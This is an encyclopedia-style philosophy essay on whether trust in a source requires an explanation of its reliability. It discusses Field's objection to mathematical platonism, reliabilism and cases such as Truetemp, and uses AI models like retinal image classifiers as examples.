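# Whether a Source's Reliability Must Be Explained Before Its Outputs Can Be Trusted

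## Reliability, evidence of reliability, and explanation of reliability

People get most of their beliefs by relying on sources such as eyesight, memory, a thermometer, a doctor, a reference book or, increasingly, an AI system. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief, asks when such reliance is reasonable. Some philosophers hold that trust in a source is questionable if nothing could explain why the source gets things right. Others reply that the source only has to get things right, or that a good record in tests is enough. Philosophers have mostly had this dispute about mathematics, logic and morality, where it is hard to see how the facts could influence what anyone believes. The dispute now also bears on AI systems that reach their answers in ways users cannot follow, and whose answers people sometimes have no other way to check.

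Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions. Testers who know nothing about what goes on inside it give it 1,000 questions whose answers they can look up. Half of the correct answers are yes, and the machine gets 980 questions right. Tossing a coin for each question would give about 500 right answers on average and hardly ever more than 550, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the score.

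Three claims about this machine are easy to confuse: that it is reliable, that someone has evidence that it is, and that someone can explain why. Its reliability depends on the machine and on the questions people ask it, and would be the same if nobody had run the test. Evidence belongs to particular people, so the testers can have it while a stranger who finds the machine in a cupboard does not. To explain the reliability, someone would have to say what it is about the machine, and about the subject of the questions, that makes the answers true so often.

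### Reliability over a range of questions

A source is anything that produces outputs someone might believe, such as a sense, memory, an instrument, a person or an AI system. Its reliability is its tendency to give true outputs over a stated range of questions, usually measured by the share of outputs that are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes two readings of that share. The frequency reading counts only what actually happens, while the propensity reading also counts what the source would do in other circumstances. A machine that answers one question by tossing a coin, happens to be right, and is then scrapped has a perfect frequency but a poor propensity, so it is not reliable in the sense of having a tendency to give true outputs. On either reading the threshold for reliability is vague, but the share must be well above 50 percent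 and can be lower than 100.

A claim about a source's reliability must specify the range of questions it covers, because the same source can do well on some questions and badly on others. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes an AI model, built by clinicians, that predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The model was right for 86.5 percent of test photographs from the collection that had supplied its training data, but for only 78.6 percent of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Within the hospital group, it was right for 85.4 percent of photographs of healthy eyes and 69.4 percent of those showing disease of the fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives the sharpest vision.

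### How the three come apart

Joy Milne, a retired nurse from Perth, Scotland, has an unusually keen sense of smell. According to Scientific American's *A Supersmeller Can Detect the Scent of Parkinson's*, she noticed a new, musky odour on her husband many years before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease. She may already have been a reliable detector of the illness then, but neither she nor anyone else had much reason to think so. In 2012 she met Tilo Kunath, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, who was sceptical and tested her. His team gave her twelve T-shirts to smell, six worn by people with Parkinson's and six by people without it. She identified all six patients but also picked one person from the other group, which seemed to be a mistake until that person was diagnosed with Parkinson's less than a year later.

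Kunath now had evidence but no explanation. The evidence was weaker than in the machine's case, since someone tossing a coin would get at least eleven of the twelve shirts right about once in 300 attempts. The explanation came later and in pieces, as chemists looked for differences in sebum, the oily substance on the skin. Walton-Doyle, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder*, measured 613 chemical features in skin swabs and found 85 that helped to separate patients from healthy people. They could name only 28 of the 85, even tentatively. It is now fairly clear that there is something for a nose to detect, but chemists are much less sure what it is.

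For some sources, there is good evidence of reliability but no explanation of it. A standard example is chicken-sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females and appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. They sort reliably without knowing how, presumably because they respond to cues they can't consciously identify. Scientists might one day find the cues, but they can already check whether the chicks are sorted correctly.

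The retinal models are a similar case, except that human experts cannot do the task. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling sex from retinal photographs. One AI model scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Roughly, given one man's retina and one woman's, it would tell which was which 97 times in 100. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, write that the features behind this performance "remain elusive", even with heat maps that mark the parts of the image to which a model responds. Their group had tried a simpler statistical method on 42 features that people can measure, such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of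 the optic disc. It gave the right answer for 80.4 percent of people over 40. The measured features may therefore explain part of the AI models' performance, but they do not seem to explain all of it.

The gap extends beyond eye photographs. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out that no widely accepted mathematical theory explains why and when deep neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, do well on cases outside their training data. They also explain why a test can still be good evidence. The success rate in a test is an unbiased estimate of the success rate over a larger pool of cases if the test cases are a random sample from that pool and the builders did not use them to choose or adjust the program. When both conditions hold, a standard calculation for 980 right answers out of 1,000 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about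 97 to 99 percent.

There can also be evidence that a source is reliable when it is not. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by facial features alone, and measured an accuracy of about 95 percent. In *Beyond Transparency*, the philosopher Durán (2026) still classes the network as unreliable, partly because developers can produce high scores by selecting the data and tuning the program's settings. If he is right, the accuracy score was misleading evidence of reliability.

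Evidence of reliability also doesn't have to come before the explanation. An engineer who designs a pocket calculator from well-understood circuits can explain why its sums will be right before anyone turns it on. In that case, the explanation is the main evidence, and a test only confirms it.

### Explaining an output and explaining reliability

"Explanation" has another common use in discussions of AI, which is likely to cause confusion. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for making the behaviour of AI programs understandable to people, and they work mostly on explaining single outputs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the literature and found explanations of individual recommendations in almost every study. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, similarly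 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them significantly.

Durán describes a typical method, LIME, which approximates a complicated program near one case with a much simpler program. If the program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. A doctor can learn from the list what influenced this prediction. But LIME can produce the same sort of list for a wrong prediction, and even from many such lists the doctor could not learn how often the program is right, let alone why.

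Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, make much the same distinction. A bank that uses a program to assess loan applications might tell a rejected applicant that an income $5,000 higher would have secured the loan. That helps the applicant to plan, and may help in disputing the decision. Whether the bank should be using the program depends on how it performs over the whole population of applicants, and Huang and Grote hold the developers and the bank responsible for showing this. Research tends to be divided in a similar way. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a field concerned mainly with a model's outputs, while other specialists study the model's quality separately.

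A complete account of the program's workings would not by itself close the gap, because an explanation can describe a model perfectly even when the model is usually wrong. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) distinguishes checking a model's reliability, by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, from checking an explanation's faithfulness, by comparing it with what the model computes.

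Schechter (2018) makes a parallel point about people in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?* Explaining how human beings came to hold their beliefs about logic does not yet explain how they came to hold mostly true ones. An explanation of reliability has two parts: how the source arrives at its outputs, and why those outputs tend to agree with the facts. Both parts are short for an ordinary thermometer. The reading depends on the height of a column of liquid, and the liquid expands as it gets warmer. Schechter thinks science has at least a sketch of both parts for eyesight. An engineer who traced every switch in the question-answering machine would have only the first part until she could also explain why the switches tend to produce the right answers.

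### Justification and undermining evidence

A belief is justified if it is reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. A traveller who reads in the official timetable that the train leaves at 9.14 has a justified belief even if the time is a misprint and the train leaves at 9.41. Someone who guesses 9.41 has a true belief without justification.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, which usually means the believer's mental life or the reasons they can bring to mind by reflection. Externalists hold that other facts can matter too, such as whether the process that produced the belief is reliable. Suppose two people have the same thoughts and experiences, but one has a reliable machine and the other has an unreliable one that looks just like it. An internalist must say that they are equally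 justified, whereas an externalist can say that only the owner of the reliable machine is justified.

A person can lose justification for a belief through evidence that contradicts it or evidence that undermines its basis. If the machine prints "yes" when asked whether a certain town lies north of Paris, and an atlas then shows the town to the south, the atlas is contradicting evidence because it indicates that the answer is false. If instead the owner learns that the machine had stored answers to 960 of the 1,000 test questions and tosses a coin for everything else, including the question about the town, that discovery is undermining evidence. It discredits the basis of the belief but leaves open where the town is. (Coin tosses on the other 40 test questions would get about 20 right, which makes 980.) The philosopher Matthew McGrath describes undermining evidence as attacking the connection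 between a belief's ground and the proposition believed. (Philosophers often call the two kinds of evidence rebutting and undercutting defeaters.) Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, gives the example of a surface that looks red under red light. The surface may really be red, but an observer who knows about the light can't tell by looking at it.

### How much explanation to ask for

The question is whether a lack of explanation can do the same damage as the news about the coin. It comes in several strengths.

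The most demanding view is that no one may trust a source without an explanation of its reliability. A strict version would require every user to have that explanation, while a milder one would require it only of experts and let everyone else rely on them, much as most people rely on bridges without knowing any engineering.

A weaker demand is that an explanation be possible in principle. Writing about mathematics, the philosopher Hartry Field argued that a belief is undermined if explaining its reliability appears impossible in principle, but not if the explanation is merely unknown. Schechter lists logic, pure mathematics, morality and basic facts about what is possible or necessary as subjects where people's reliability is puzzling, because such facts do not seem to cause anyone's beliefs.

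The remaining option is that no explanation is needed, which people hold for different reasons. Reliabilism, developed mainly by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show or explain that reliability. The record view is that evidence of past success can justify trust without an explanation of that success. Oh and Jin accept something close to the record view for prediction, but they deny that a good predictor reveals the mechanism behind what it predicts.

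Milne's history shows where these views disagree. Before the T-shirt test, she had almost no record of identifying people with Parkinson's. If her nose was in fact reliable, a reliabilist can count her beliefs about who had the disease as justified even then, while a supporter of the record view would want to see some results. After the test, someone who requires an actual explanation would still have told Kunath to wait for the chemists. He could have met Field's demand without waiting, because a smell could have a chemical explanation. The question-answering machine is harder to judge by these views. Its testers do not know whether an explanation of its success is possible, and its owner may want to ask it a 1,001st question whose answer nobody can look up.

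## Field's demand that reliability be explainable

Field's demand grew out of a problem about numbers. Numbers do not seem to have a location or to cause anything, so it is hard to see how the number 28 could cause anyone to believe something about it. Yet people seem to know a good deal about 28, for instance that it is a perfect number, meaning it equals the sum of its smaller divisors (1, 2, 4, 7 and 14).

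### Benacerraf's problem

Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, set two conditions on any account of mathematics. First, it should treat mathematical sentences as true in the same sort of way as other sentences. "There are at least three large cities older than New York" is true because there are such cities, so "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" should be true because there are such numbers. Second, the account must explain how people know the mathematics they know.

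Each condition is easy to meet on its own. Platonists hold that numbers and other mathematical objects exist outside space and time, independently of what anyone thinks. They can treat the sentences about cities and numbers in the same way, but how anyone finds out about such objects is a mystery. Other philosophers have said that a mathematical statement is true if it follows from certain axioms, the basic statements from which proofs start. This removes the mystery, since people can write down a proof and check it. But they still have to explain why following from those axioms amounts to being true.

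Benacerraf's case against platonism relied on the causal theory of knowledge, which says that a person knows something only if she has a suitable causal connection with the things it is about. In his example, Hermione knows that the black object in her hand is a truffle, and its being a truffle helps explain why she believes this. No such connection seems possible with the number 28. The logician Kurt Gödel had suggested that people perceive mathematical objects through a kind of intuition, because the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf replied that the comparison with eyesight has little content until someone explains how the axioms do this, whereas science has begun to explain how people see.

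Goldman proposed the causal theory in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) for empirical propositions only, not for mathematics, and he later gave it up. *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (Clarke-Doane 2016) points out that the theory also seems to fail for general truths and distant events. Someone who knows that copper conducts electricity has had no contact with most of the world's copper. *Benacerraf, Field, and the agreement of mathematicians* (Nutting 2018) gives the example of germanium. Chemists knew some of its properties before anyone had found a sample, though Nutting allows that they may have interacted with it indirectly.

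### Field's argument

The problem did not depend entirely on the causal theory, and it survived that theory's decline. Field restated it in *Realism, Mathematics and Modality* (1989) without any theory of what knowledge is, and even without the word "knows". He asked platonists to explain why, when mathematicians accept a mathematical sentence, things are generally as the sentence states. For example, mathematicians accept that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and there are.

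1. Suppose that mathematical objects exist and that the standard theories describe them correctly.
2. Suppose also that there are reasons to believe in these objects. The theories may seem obviously right, for example, or science may be unable to do without them.
3. Mathematicians' beliefs then match the facts about these objects far too well for the match to be luck, so something should explain it.
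4. But the objects do not cause the beliefs, the beliefs do not create the objects, and nothing else seems to connect them. An explanation therefore appears impossible in principle.
5. This appearance "tends to undermine the belief in mathematical entities", whatever reasons there were for holding it.

Proof only partly explains why mathematicians are reliable. If they start from true axioms and reason well, it is no surprise that their theorems are true, but the platonist still has to explain why they start from true axioms. Nutting discusses what the philosopher Øystein Linnebo calls the Boring Explanation, which is that a mathematician went to school, learned a theory and became good at applying it, and that the theory happens to be true. She agrees with Linnebo that this does not answer Field, because it does not explain why schools teach a true theory.

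Field compared the platonist to someone who claims to be right about nearly everything that happens each day in a remote village in Nepal, although nothing connects that person's beliefs to the village. Most people would be suspicious of the claim without consulting a theory of knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because someone could go to the village and check, whereas the only way to check mathematicians' beliefs about pure mathematics against the numbers is to do more mathematics. So it is hard to see how a test record like the question-answering machine's could make up for the missing explanation.

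### What Field does not ask for

A source fails Field's demand only when someone's view of the source and its subject seems to rule out an explanation of its reliability. Field does not require anyone to have the explanation now. Clarke-Doane thinks that would be far too strict, because people were presumably justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone could say why eyesight is reliable. He finds it less plausible that they would have been justified if such an explanation had seemed to them impossible in principle.

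Field lets people use what they already believe to explain a source's reliability, so he is not raising a general sceptical doubt. A sceptic who asks how anyone can be sure they are not a brain in a vat won't be satisfied by any account of eyesight, since scientists learned about light, eyes and evolution by using their senses. Field allows a defender of eyesight to take the physics and biology for granted and then explain how creatures with reliable eyes evolved and how those eyes work. A platonist may likewise take all of mathematics for granted, but Field thinks that even then the platonist can't explain why mathematicians' beliefs match the mathematical facts.

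The philosophers John Burgess and Gideon Rosen argued that any epistemological attack on platonism must depend either on a dubious theory of knowledge or on reasoning that resembles dubious scepticism about the senses. Liggins (2006), in *Is there a good epistemological argument against platonism?*, replies that Field's argument depends on neither.

It is less clear what the argument would undermine if it worked. *What is Field's Epistemological Objection to Platonism?* distinguishes two readings. Clarke-Doane takes Field to be saying that people's mathematical beliefs, understood as the platonist understands them, would lose their justification. Liggins takes the target to be the belief that platonic objects exist. Nutting agrees with Liggins, and points out that a person can give up platonism and still believe that 2 + 3 = 5. Field, a fictionalist, thinks that there are no numbers and that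 "2 + 3 = 5" is correct only according to standard mathematics, much as "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is correct only according to the stories.

On Clarke-Doane's reading, someone who cannot see how an explanation is possible has a reason to stop trusting the source. This reading matters most for the wider question of when to trust a source. On Liggins's reading, the same person has a reason to change their mind about what mathematicians are describing, but could still trust them about what follows from what. However, Clarke-Doane's reading needs a premise about what justified belief requires, so Field's objection would depend on disputed claims about justification even if it does not depend on the causal theory. *Neutrality and Force in Field's Epistemological Objection to Platonism* (2024) argues more generally that no existing version of the objection both avoids controversial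 assumptions of this kind and has much force against platonists.

Nutting also doubts that Field improved on Benacerraf. Field asks about mathematicians as a group, and mathematicians agree with one another to a remarkable degree. Nutting calls the need to explain this agreement the "sociological challenge", and fictionalists have to meet it as much as platonists do. Someone who thinks there are no numbers still has to explain why mathematicians all over the world accept the same claims about them, perhaps by appeal to convention. Apart from this challenge, she thinks Field's argument is only a minor reformulation of Benacerraf's problem. She suggests that Field may be assuming, without saying so, that platonists need something like perception of mathematical objects. If she is right, part of what made the causal theory controversial remains in his argument. The best test is whether a platonist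 could satisfy Field without any such perception, and Field thinks one kind of platonist can.

### Full-blooded platonism and the continuum hypothesis

Balaguer (1995), in *A Platonist Epistemology*, tries to give Field the explanation he wanted. His full-blooded platonism is the view that every possible mathematical object exists, where "possible" means only that describing the object involves no contradiction. He applies this to Field's village example. If every possible Nepalese village existed, anyone who imagined one in consistent detail would have true beliefs about some village without visiting or telephoning it. Not every possible village exists, but on his view every possible mathematical object does, so consistent mathematical beliefs would be true of some mathematical objects in the same way.

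Mathematicians have some skill at telling consistent theories from inconsistent ones, and they use it when deciding what to accept, so the theories they accept are usually consistent. If full-blooded platonism is true, every consistent theory of pure mathematics correctly describes some mathematical objects, so the theories mathematicians accept usually do too. This explains their reliability without requiring them to have contact with those objects. Their skill at judging consistency also needs explaining, but Balaguer argues that opponents of platonism need that explanation too and that platonists can borrow it.

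The continuum hypothesis shows what difference this makes. Although both sets are infinite, the set of real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, is larger than the set of whole numbers. According to the hypothesis, no set has a size in between. The standard axioms of set theory don't settle whether this is true, because if they are consistent, they remain consistent when either the hypothesis or its denial is added.

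If one mathematician adopts the hypothesis and another adopts its denial, an ordinary platonist thinks that exactly one of them is right, because there is a single universe of sets. But both have had the same training, both have avoided contradiction, and neither has any contact with the sets, so nothing seems to explain why that one is right. A full-blooded platonist doesn't have to explain this, because on that view there are sets of both kinds and each mathematician correctly describes one of them. They do not contradict each other, since they mean different things by "set". Balaguer compares the sentence "Aristotle married Jackie Kennedy and Aristotle did not marry Jackie Kennedy", which is not a contradiction if the first "Aristotle" refers to the shipping magnate Onassis and the second to the philosopher.

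An ordinary platonist could decline to take sides on the continuum hypothesis, and Clarke-Doane observes that most do. That will not help with axioms that mathematicians already use, such as the axiom of choice, which says roughly that one can always select a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. As with the continuum hypothesis, both the axiom and its denial are consistent with the other axioms, if those are consistent. Most mathematicians accept the axiom of choice, and an ordinary platonist who agrees with them has to explain why they picked the true option.

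Field accepts Balaguer's explanation. In a passage from *Recent Debates about the A Priori* (2005) that Clarke-Doane quotes, Field describes such views as ones on which "any view we had had of them would have been correct", and says that they seem to make mathematical knowledge intelligible. This is some evidence against Nutting's suspicion, since the explanation involves no perception of numbers and no causal link with them. It also suggests what Field counts as an explanation, although it doesn't provide a definition. Clarke-Doane points out that eyesight does not work this way, because people who had very different beliefs about their surroundings would mostly be wrong. He thinks the reasonable demand is instead for safety, roughly that people could not easily have gone wrong, and that ordinary platonists may be able to show that too.

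An obvious objection is that Balaguer's explanation is trivial, since any platonist could declare the standard axioms true and conclude that whatever leads people to accept them is reliable. Balaguer agrees that such an explanation would be trivial, because it assumes the mathematics in question and describes no method that works in general. He claims to have described a general method, which is to accept only consistent theories. A critic might still say that mathematicians have never heard of full-blooded platonism and so are right only by luck. Balaguer replies that people who trust their eyes are no better placed, since most of them could not show that the world is of a kind that produces accurate perceptions. Field asked only why mathematicians are reliable, so answering him does not require mathematicians to prove that they are.

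The explanation works only if full-blooded platonism is true, and the view has odd consequences. On this view, "2 + 2 = 5" is true of some part of the mathematical realm, and Balaguer has to say that the sentence is false because people normally mean the standard numbers. Many disputes about axioms become disputes about which objects to study, or about which kind of set is broader. Balaguer thinks this fits mathematical practice, in which nobody rejects a consistent and interesting theory on the grounds that its objects do not exist.

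### Field's view of justification

Field's demand concerns when a belief loses its standing, and his unusual view of that standing starts from the idea that some things are reasonable by default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, a person can be entitled to accept a default reasonable proposition without any evidence for it. The basic rules of logic are natural candidates, because anyone who tried to argue for them would have to use them. According to Janvid's *Empirical Indefeasibility and Nonfactuality*, Field also holds that no empirical evidence can count against certain rules.

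Default reasonableness is compatible with Field's demand, even though a belief that needs no evidence may not seem to need an explanation of its reliability. It concerns where people may start, and a belief that is reasonable at the start can still become unreasonable later. Field's argument against platonism grants that mathematical theories are initially plausible. The philosopher Topey argues more generally that platonists cannot escape the problem by adopting a theory on which knowledge of abstract objects comes easily, without any contact with them. He thinks an argument adapted from Benacerraf's and Field's still succeeds against them.

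Field also holds, more unusually, that calling a belief or a method reasonable evaluates it rather than reporting a fact about it. In *Epistemology without metaphysics*, he denies that rules for forming beliefs can be correct or incorrect in any straightforward sense. He allows that some are better than others, but only relative to a person's goals, and he doubts that any are best. The later *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective* applies a view of this kind to scepticism and to how people might revise their ways of forming beliefs.

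*A remark on Field's evaluative notion of Apriority*, a short blog post, raises a natural objection. Suppose one person believes whatever comes to mind, another whatever feels good, and a third whatever a particular preacher says. If they want true beliefs, the methods that more reliably produce truths are objectively better for them. Field can accept much of this, because he lets goals settle such comparisons. But he rejects the reliabilist view that reliability is what makes a belief justified. He thinks reliability is something people value in a method, and that there is no further fact about whether they are justified.

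If Field is right about this, his own demand must be a policy recommendation, not a discovery about the nature of justification. The policy is to give up a belief, or at least become less confident in it, when one's own view of the world rules out any explanation of why it should be right. The case for the policy then rests on examples such as the Nepalese village, where ignoring it looks foolish.

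### Logic and morality

Clarke-Doane notes that Field's argument needs only the claim that the truths in question are independent of human minds and languages. It does not depend on numbers being strange objects, so philosophers have been able to raise the same problem about other subjects where the claim of independence is attractive.

Schechter uses the example of a coin tossed a thousand times to show why the match between people's logical beliefs and the facts calls for an explanation. Suppose the coin lands heads on every prime-numbered toss and tails on all the rest. Anyone would suspect that something was controlling it. People's beliefs about logic show a similarly striking pattern, since they are mostly true. Some philosophers reply that this sort of explanation is appropriate only for beliefs about the physical world. Schechter answers that beliefs are themselves part of the physical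 world, even when their subject matter is not.

According to Schechter, a person who cannot see how to explain the match between people's logical beliefs and the logical facts holds several views that are in tension, and can relieve the tension by giving up any of them. She could deny that people are reliable about logic, that logic is independent of human minds, or that logical facts play no part in causing beliefs. For elementary logic, he thinks doubting people's reliability would be far less reasonable than giving up one of the other claims.

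Schechter also thinks that an explanation is probably available. People arrive at their beliefs about logic by reasoning, so if their reasoning is reliable, those beliefs will tend to be true. And their reasoning may be reliable because their ancestors survived more often when they reasoned well. An ancestor who knew that a lion was in one of two caves, and saw that it was not in the left one, did better by concluding that it was in the right one. Schechter does not claim that this evolutionary story is correct in detail. He offers it as a proof of concept, which is enough to meet Field's demand.

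Field doubts that evolution can explain why people accept the correct logic. Biologists say that evolution selected hearts for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise, because hearts that pumped silently would still have spread, whereas hearts that only thumped would not. To say that evolution selected people for accepting the *correct* logic, and not just the logic they do accept, one would have to imagine a world where a radically different logic was correct. Field thinks that nobody knows how to reason about such a world. Schechter replies that this objection would undermine every evolutionary explanation, since one could equally ask whether evolution selected hearts for pumping blood or for pumping blood in a world where ordinary logic is correct. He adds that people's ancestors would probably have benefited from any logic that was roughly correct, powerful enough to be useful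 and simple enough to use. More than one logic fits that description, so the advantage did not depend on accepting a specific one.

The same kind of explanation is harder to give for morality. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution has strongly shaped what people value. For example, parents who cared for their children left more descendants, so it is no surprise that most people think parents ought to do so. A moral realist, who thinks that moral truths do not depend on what anyone values, must say how evolution was related to those truths. If it was unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had led people to them. The realist could say that evolution favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but Street thinks this is worse science than the simpler claim that certain attitudes helped people to survive and have children. Someone who reasoned badly about a lion might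 be eaten, but it is much less clear how being wrong about what is morally right, as opposed to having unhelpful attitudes, would have harmed anyone's chances of survival.

Balaguer's solution is not much help to a moral realist. Set theorists can accept that there are sets of both kinds and choose which to study. But someone who learns that eating meat is wrong according to one true morality and permissible according to another still has to decide what to do. David Enoch, a moral realist, sets out the problem at length in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) and answers it with a third-factor explanation, in which something else accounts for both the moral facts and people's beliefs about them.

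## The reliabilist view that being reliable is enough

Reliabilists, unlike Field, think reliability is what makes a belief justified. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave the theory its best-known form.

Goldman wanted to define justified belief without using words such as "evidence" or "good reason", which would raise the same question again. He noted that wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs that are often false, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce justified beliefs that are mostly true. Beliefs formed in more reliable ways are also better justified. Someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one far away, and is less likely to be wrong.

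The process that produced the belief has to be reliable. Goldman says that if Nelson arrives at a complicated theorem through hopelessly confused reasoning, his belief is not justified, even though a true mathematical statement could not have been false and so nobody who believes one can be mistaken about it. Goldman's theory is therefore historical, in that whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to hold it. Someone who has forgotten the excellent evidence they once had for a belief may still be justified in holding it, even if they could not defend it now.

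### Goldman's conditions

The theory's base clause covers processes, such as seeing, that do not start from other beliefs. If such a process is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified.

Reliabilism needs a separate condition for inference, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. A bookkeeper who adds perfectly will still get wrong totals from a ledger full of errors. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if a sufficient proportion of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. An inferred belief is justified if the inference is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from are justified. Those beliefs may depend on earlier ones, but the chain can end with something the person simply saw. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* points out that this avoids a regress that troubles philosophers who want a reason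 for every belief, since each reason would need another.

Goldman acknowledges that a long chain of fairly reliable steps can be very unreliable as a whole. If each of twenty independent steps has a 95 percent chance of being right, and one mistake spoils the result, the chain will be right only about 36 percent of the time. He replies that the everyday idea of justification, which he is trying to capture, took shape without anyone noticing this problem, and that the clauses of his theory could be made stricter.

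Goldman added a further condition because of an imagined case in which Jones has accurate memories of being seven. Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of it. Jones still believes his memories. They come from a reliable process, but it seems unreasonable of him to ignore what his parents told him.

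Goldman rejects the obvious remedy of requiring Jones to believe, with justification, that his memory is reliable, because it would make his definition of justification circular. He also objects to any requirement that people have beliefs about the origins of their beliefs, because animals and young children have none. A toddler who sees the dog on the sofa is surely justified in believing that it is there, and much of reliabilism's appeal is that it allows for this. If justification required evidence that one's eyes are reliable, or an explanation of why they are, toddlers would have almost no justified beliefs, and many adults would have few.

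Goldman's own remedy, which can be called the availability condition, requires that the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. Jones had one, since he could have thought properly about what his parents said. He would have lost some true beliefs by doing so, but he could not have known that. Goldman admits that "available" is vague. He means only that people should recall the evidence they have and work out what follows from it, not that they must always gather new evidence.

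### Norman and Truetemp

The philosopher Laurence BonJour thought that reliability was not enough even with this condition. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) sets out his examples of people who really are clairvoyant and who each correctly believe that the President is in New York. Samantha has evidence that he is somewhere else. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed. Maud's friends have given her a lot of evidence that nobody has such a power. Norman has no evidence either way about his power or the President's location.

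Keith Lehrer gives the example of a man called Truetemp. A surgeon has implanted a tiny, accurate thermometer in his head that makes him think of the correct temperature. Truetemp doesn't know about the device, is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and never checks a real thermometer. One day he thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp plainly does not *know* the temperature.

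| Believer | Can explain the reliability? | Has evidence of reliability? | Has evidence against the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha | No | No | Yes, it contradicts the belief |
| Casper | No | No | Yes, it undermines the belief |
| Maud | No | No | Yes, it undermines the belief |
| Norman | No | No | No |
| Truetemp | No | No | Disputed |

Goldman's availability condition rules out justification for Samantha, Casper and Maud, who would give up their beliefs if they used their evidence properly, but not for Norman, who has no such evidence.

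Truetemp's entry is disputed because of a reply by Alvin Plantinga, which exapologist discusses in the blog post *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* (2010). Plantinga argues that Truetemp has evidence against his belief. Truetemp presumably thinks he is built like other people, none of whom can sense the exact temperature, and everyone he meets scoffs at his claim. Nobody scoffs in Lehrer's story, but the point about other people is harder to dismiss. If Plantinga is right, the availability condition may cover Truetemp, and perhaps Norman too, if Norman knows that other people are not clairvoyant.

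Norman and Truetemp lack both an explanation and evidence of reliability, so it is unclear which lack makes their beliefs seem unreasonable. BonJour's later version of the example also combines the two. *Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel 2012) quotes BonJour's description of Amanda, a clairvoyant who has never checked whether her beliefs are true and to whom their origin is "a total mystery".

We can test whether trust requires an explanation by supplying evidence of reliability without one. Suppose Norman writes down his next 100 clairvoyant beliefs, compares them with the newspapers and finds that 98 were true. He still can't explain his power, but relying on it no longer seems irresponsible. Truetemp could likewise check his temperature beliefs against a thermometer without ever learning about the surgery. Goldman makes a similar point about an imaginary world in which a benevolent demon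 makes wishes come true. He is unsure whether wishful thinking would justify beliefs there, but he thinks they would clearly be justified if people had learned from experience that it worked and relied on that experience.

These examples therefore do little to support the demand for an explanation. Telling Truetemp how the device worked would help him too, but mainly by giving him evidence that his thoughts about the temperature are accurate. BonJour allows that an outside observer who knew Norman was reliable could use him like a thermometer. He objects that Norman doesn't know this about himself. Suppose Norman also believed, for ordinary reasons, that the Attorney General was in Chicago, and had to bet on either that belief or his clairvoyant one. BonJour thinks it would be rational to bet on the belief about the Attorney General.

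### Replies to the examples

Reliabilists can accept that Norman is justified and say that BonJour asks too much of people. Hauptli quotes the philosopher Robert Fogelin on proprioception, the sense by which people can tell where their limbs are without looking. Most people have never heard of it, and the belief that there are only five senses rules it out. These people have not reflected on its reliability, yet they are not irresponsible in believing that their legs are slightly apart.

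Goldman later agreed that Norman and Truetemp seem to lack knowledge, and tried to explain the impression away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that people keep mental lists of processes they have found to be reliable or unreliable, and judge a new case by its resemblance to those processes. Clairvoyance resembles other supposed psychic powers, which most people list as unreliable. Nagel finds this less convincing for Truetemp, whose implant does not resemble anything on either list. One might expect people to have no opinion about such a case, and Goldman does not explain why they react negatively.

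Jack Lyons makes a larger concession by adding a second requirement, so reliability alone is no longer enough. A belief reached without inference must also come from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Norman's clairvoyance fails this test if it came from a recent accident with radioactive waste.

Nagel argues that Amanda and Truetemp are not reliable. The implant only puts a thought into Truetemp's head, and the thought becomes a belief only if he accepts it. People who notice an odd thought normally stop to ask where it came from, and this checking is reliable only if they have relevant information. Truetemp has none and accepts the thought anyway, which is generally a bad way to form beliefs. A critic could respond that the implant makes him accept only thoughts about the temperature, and those are always right.

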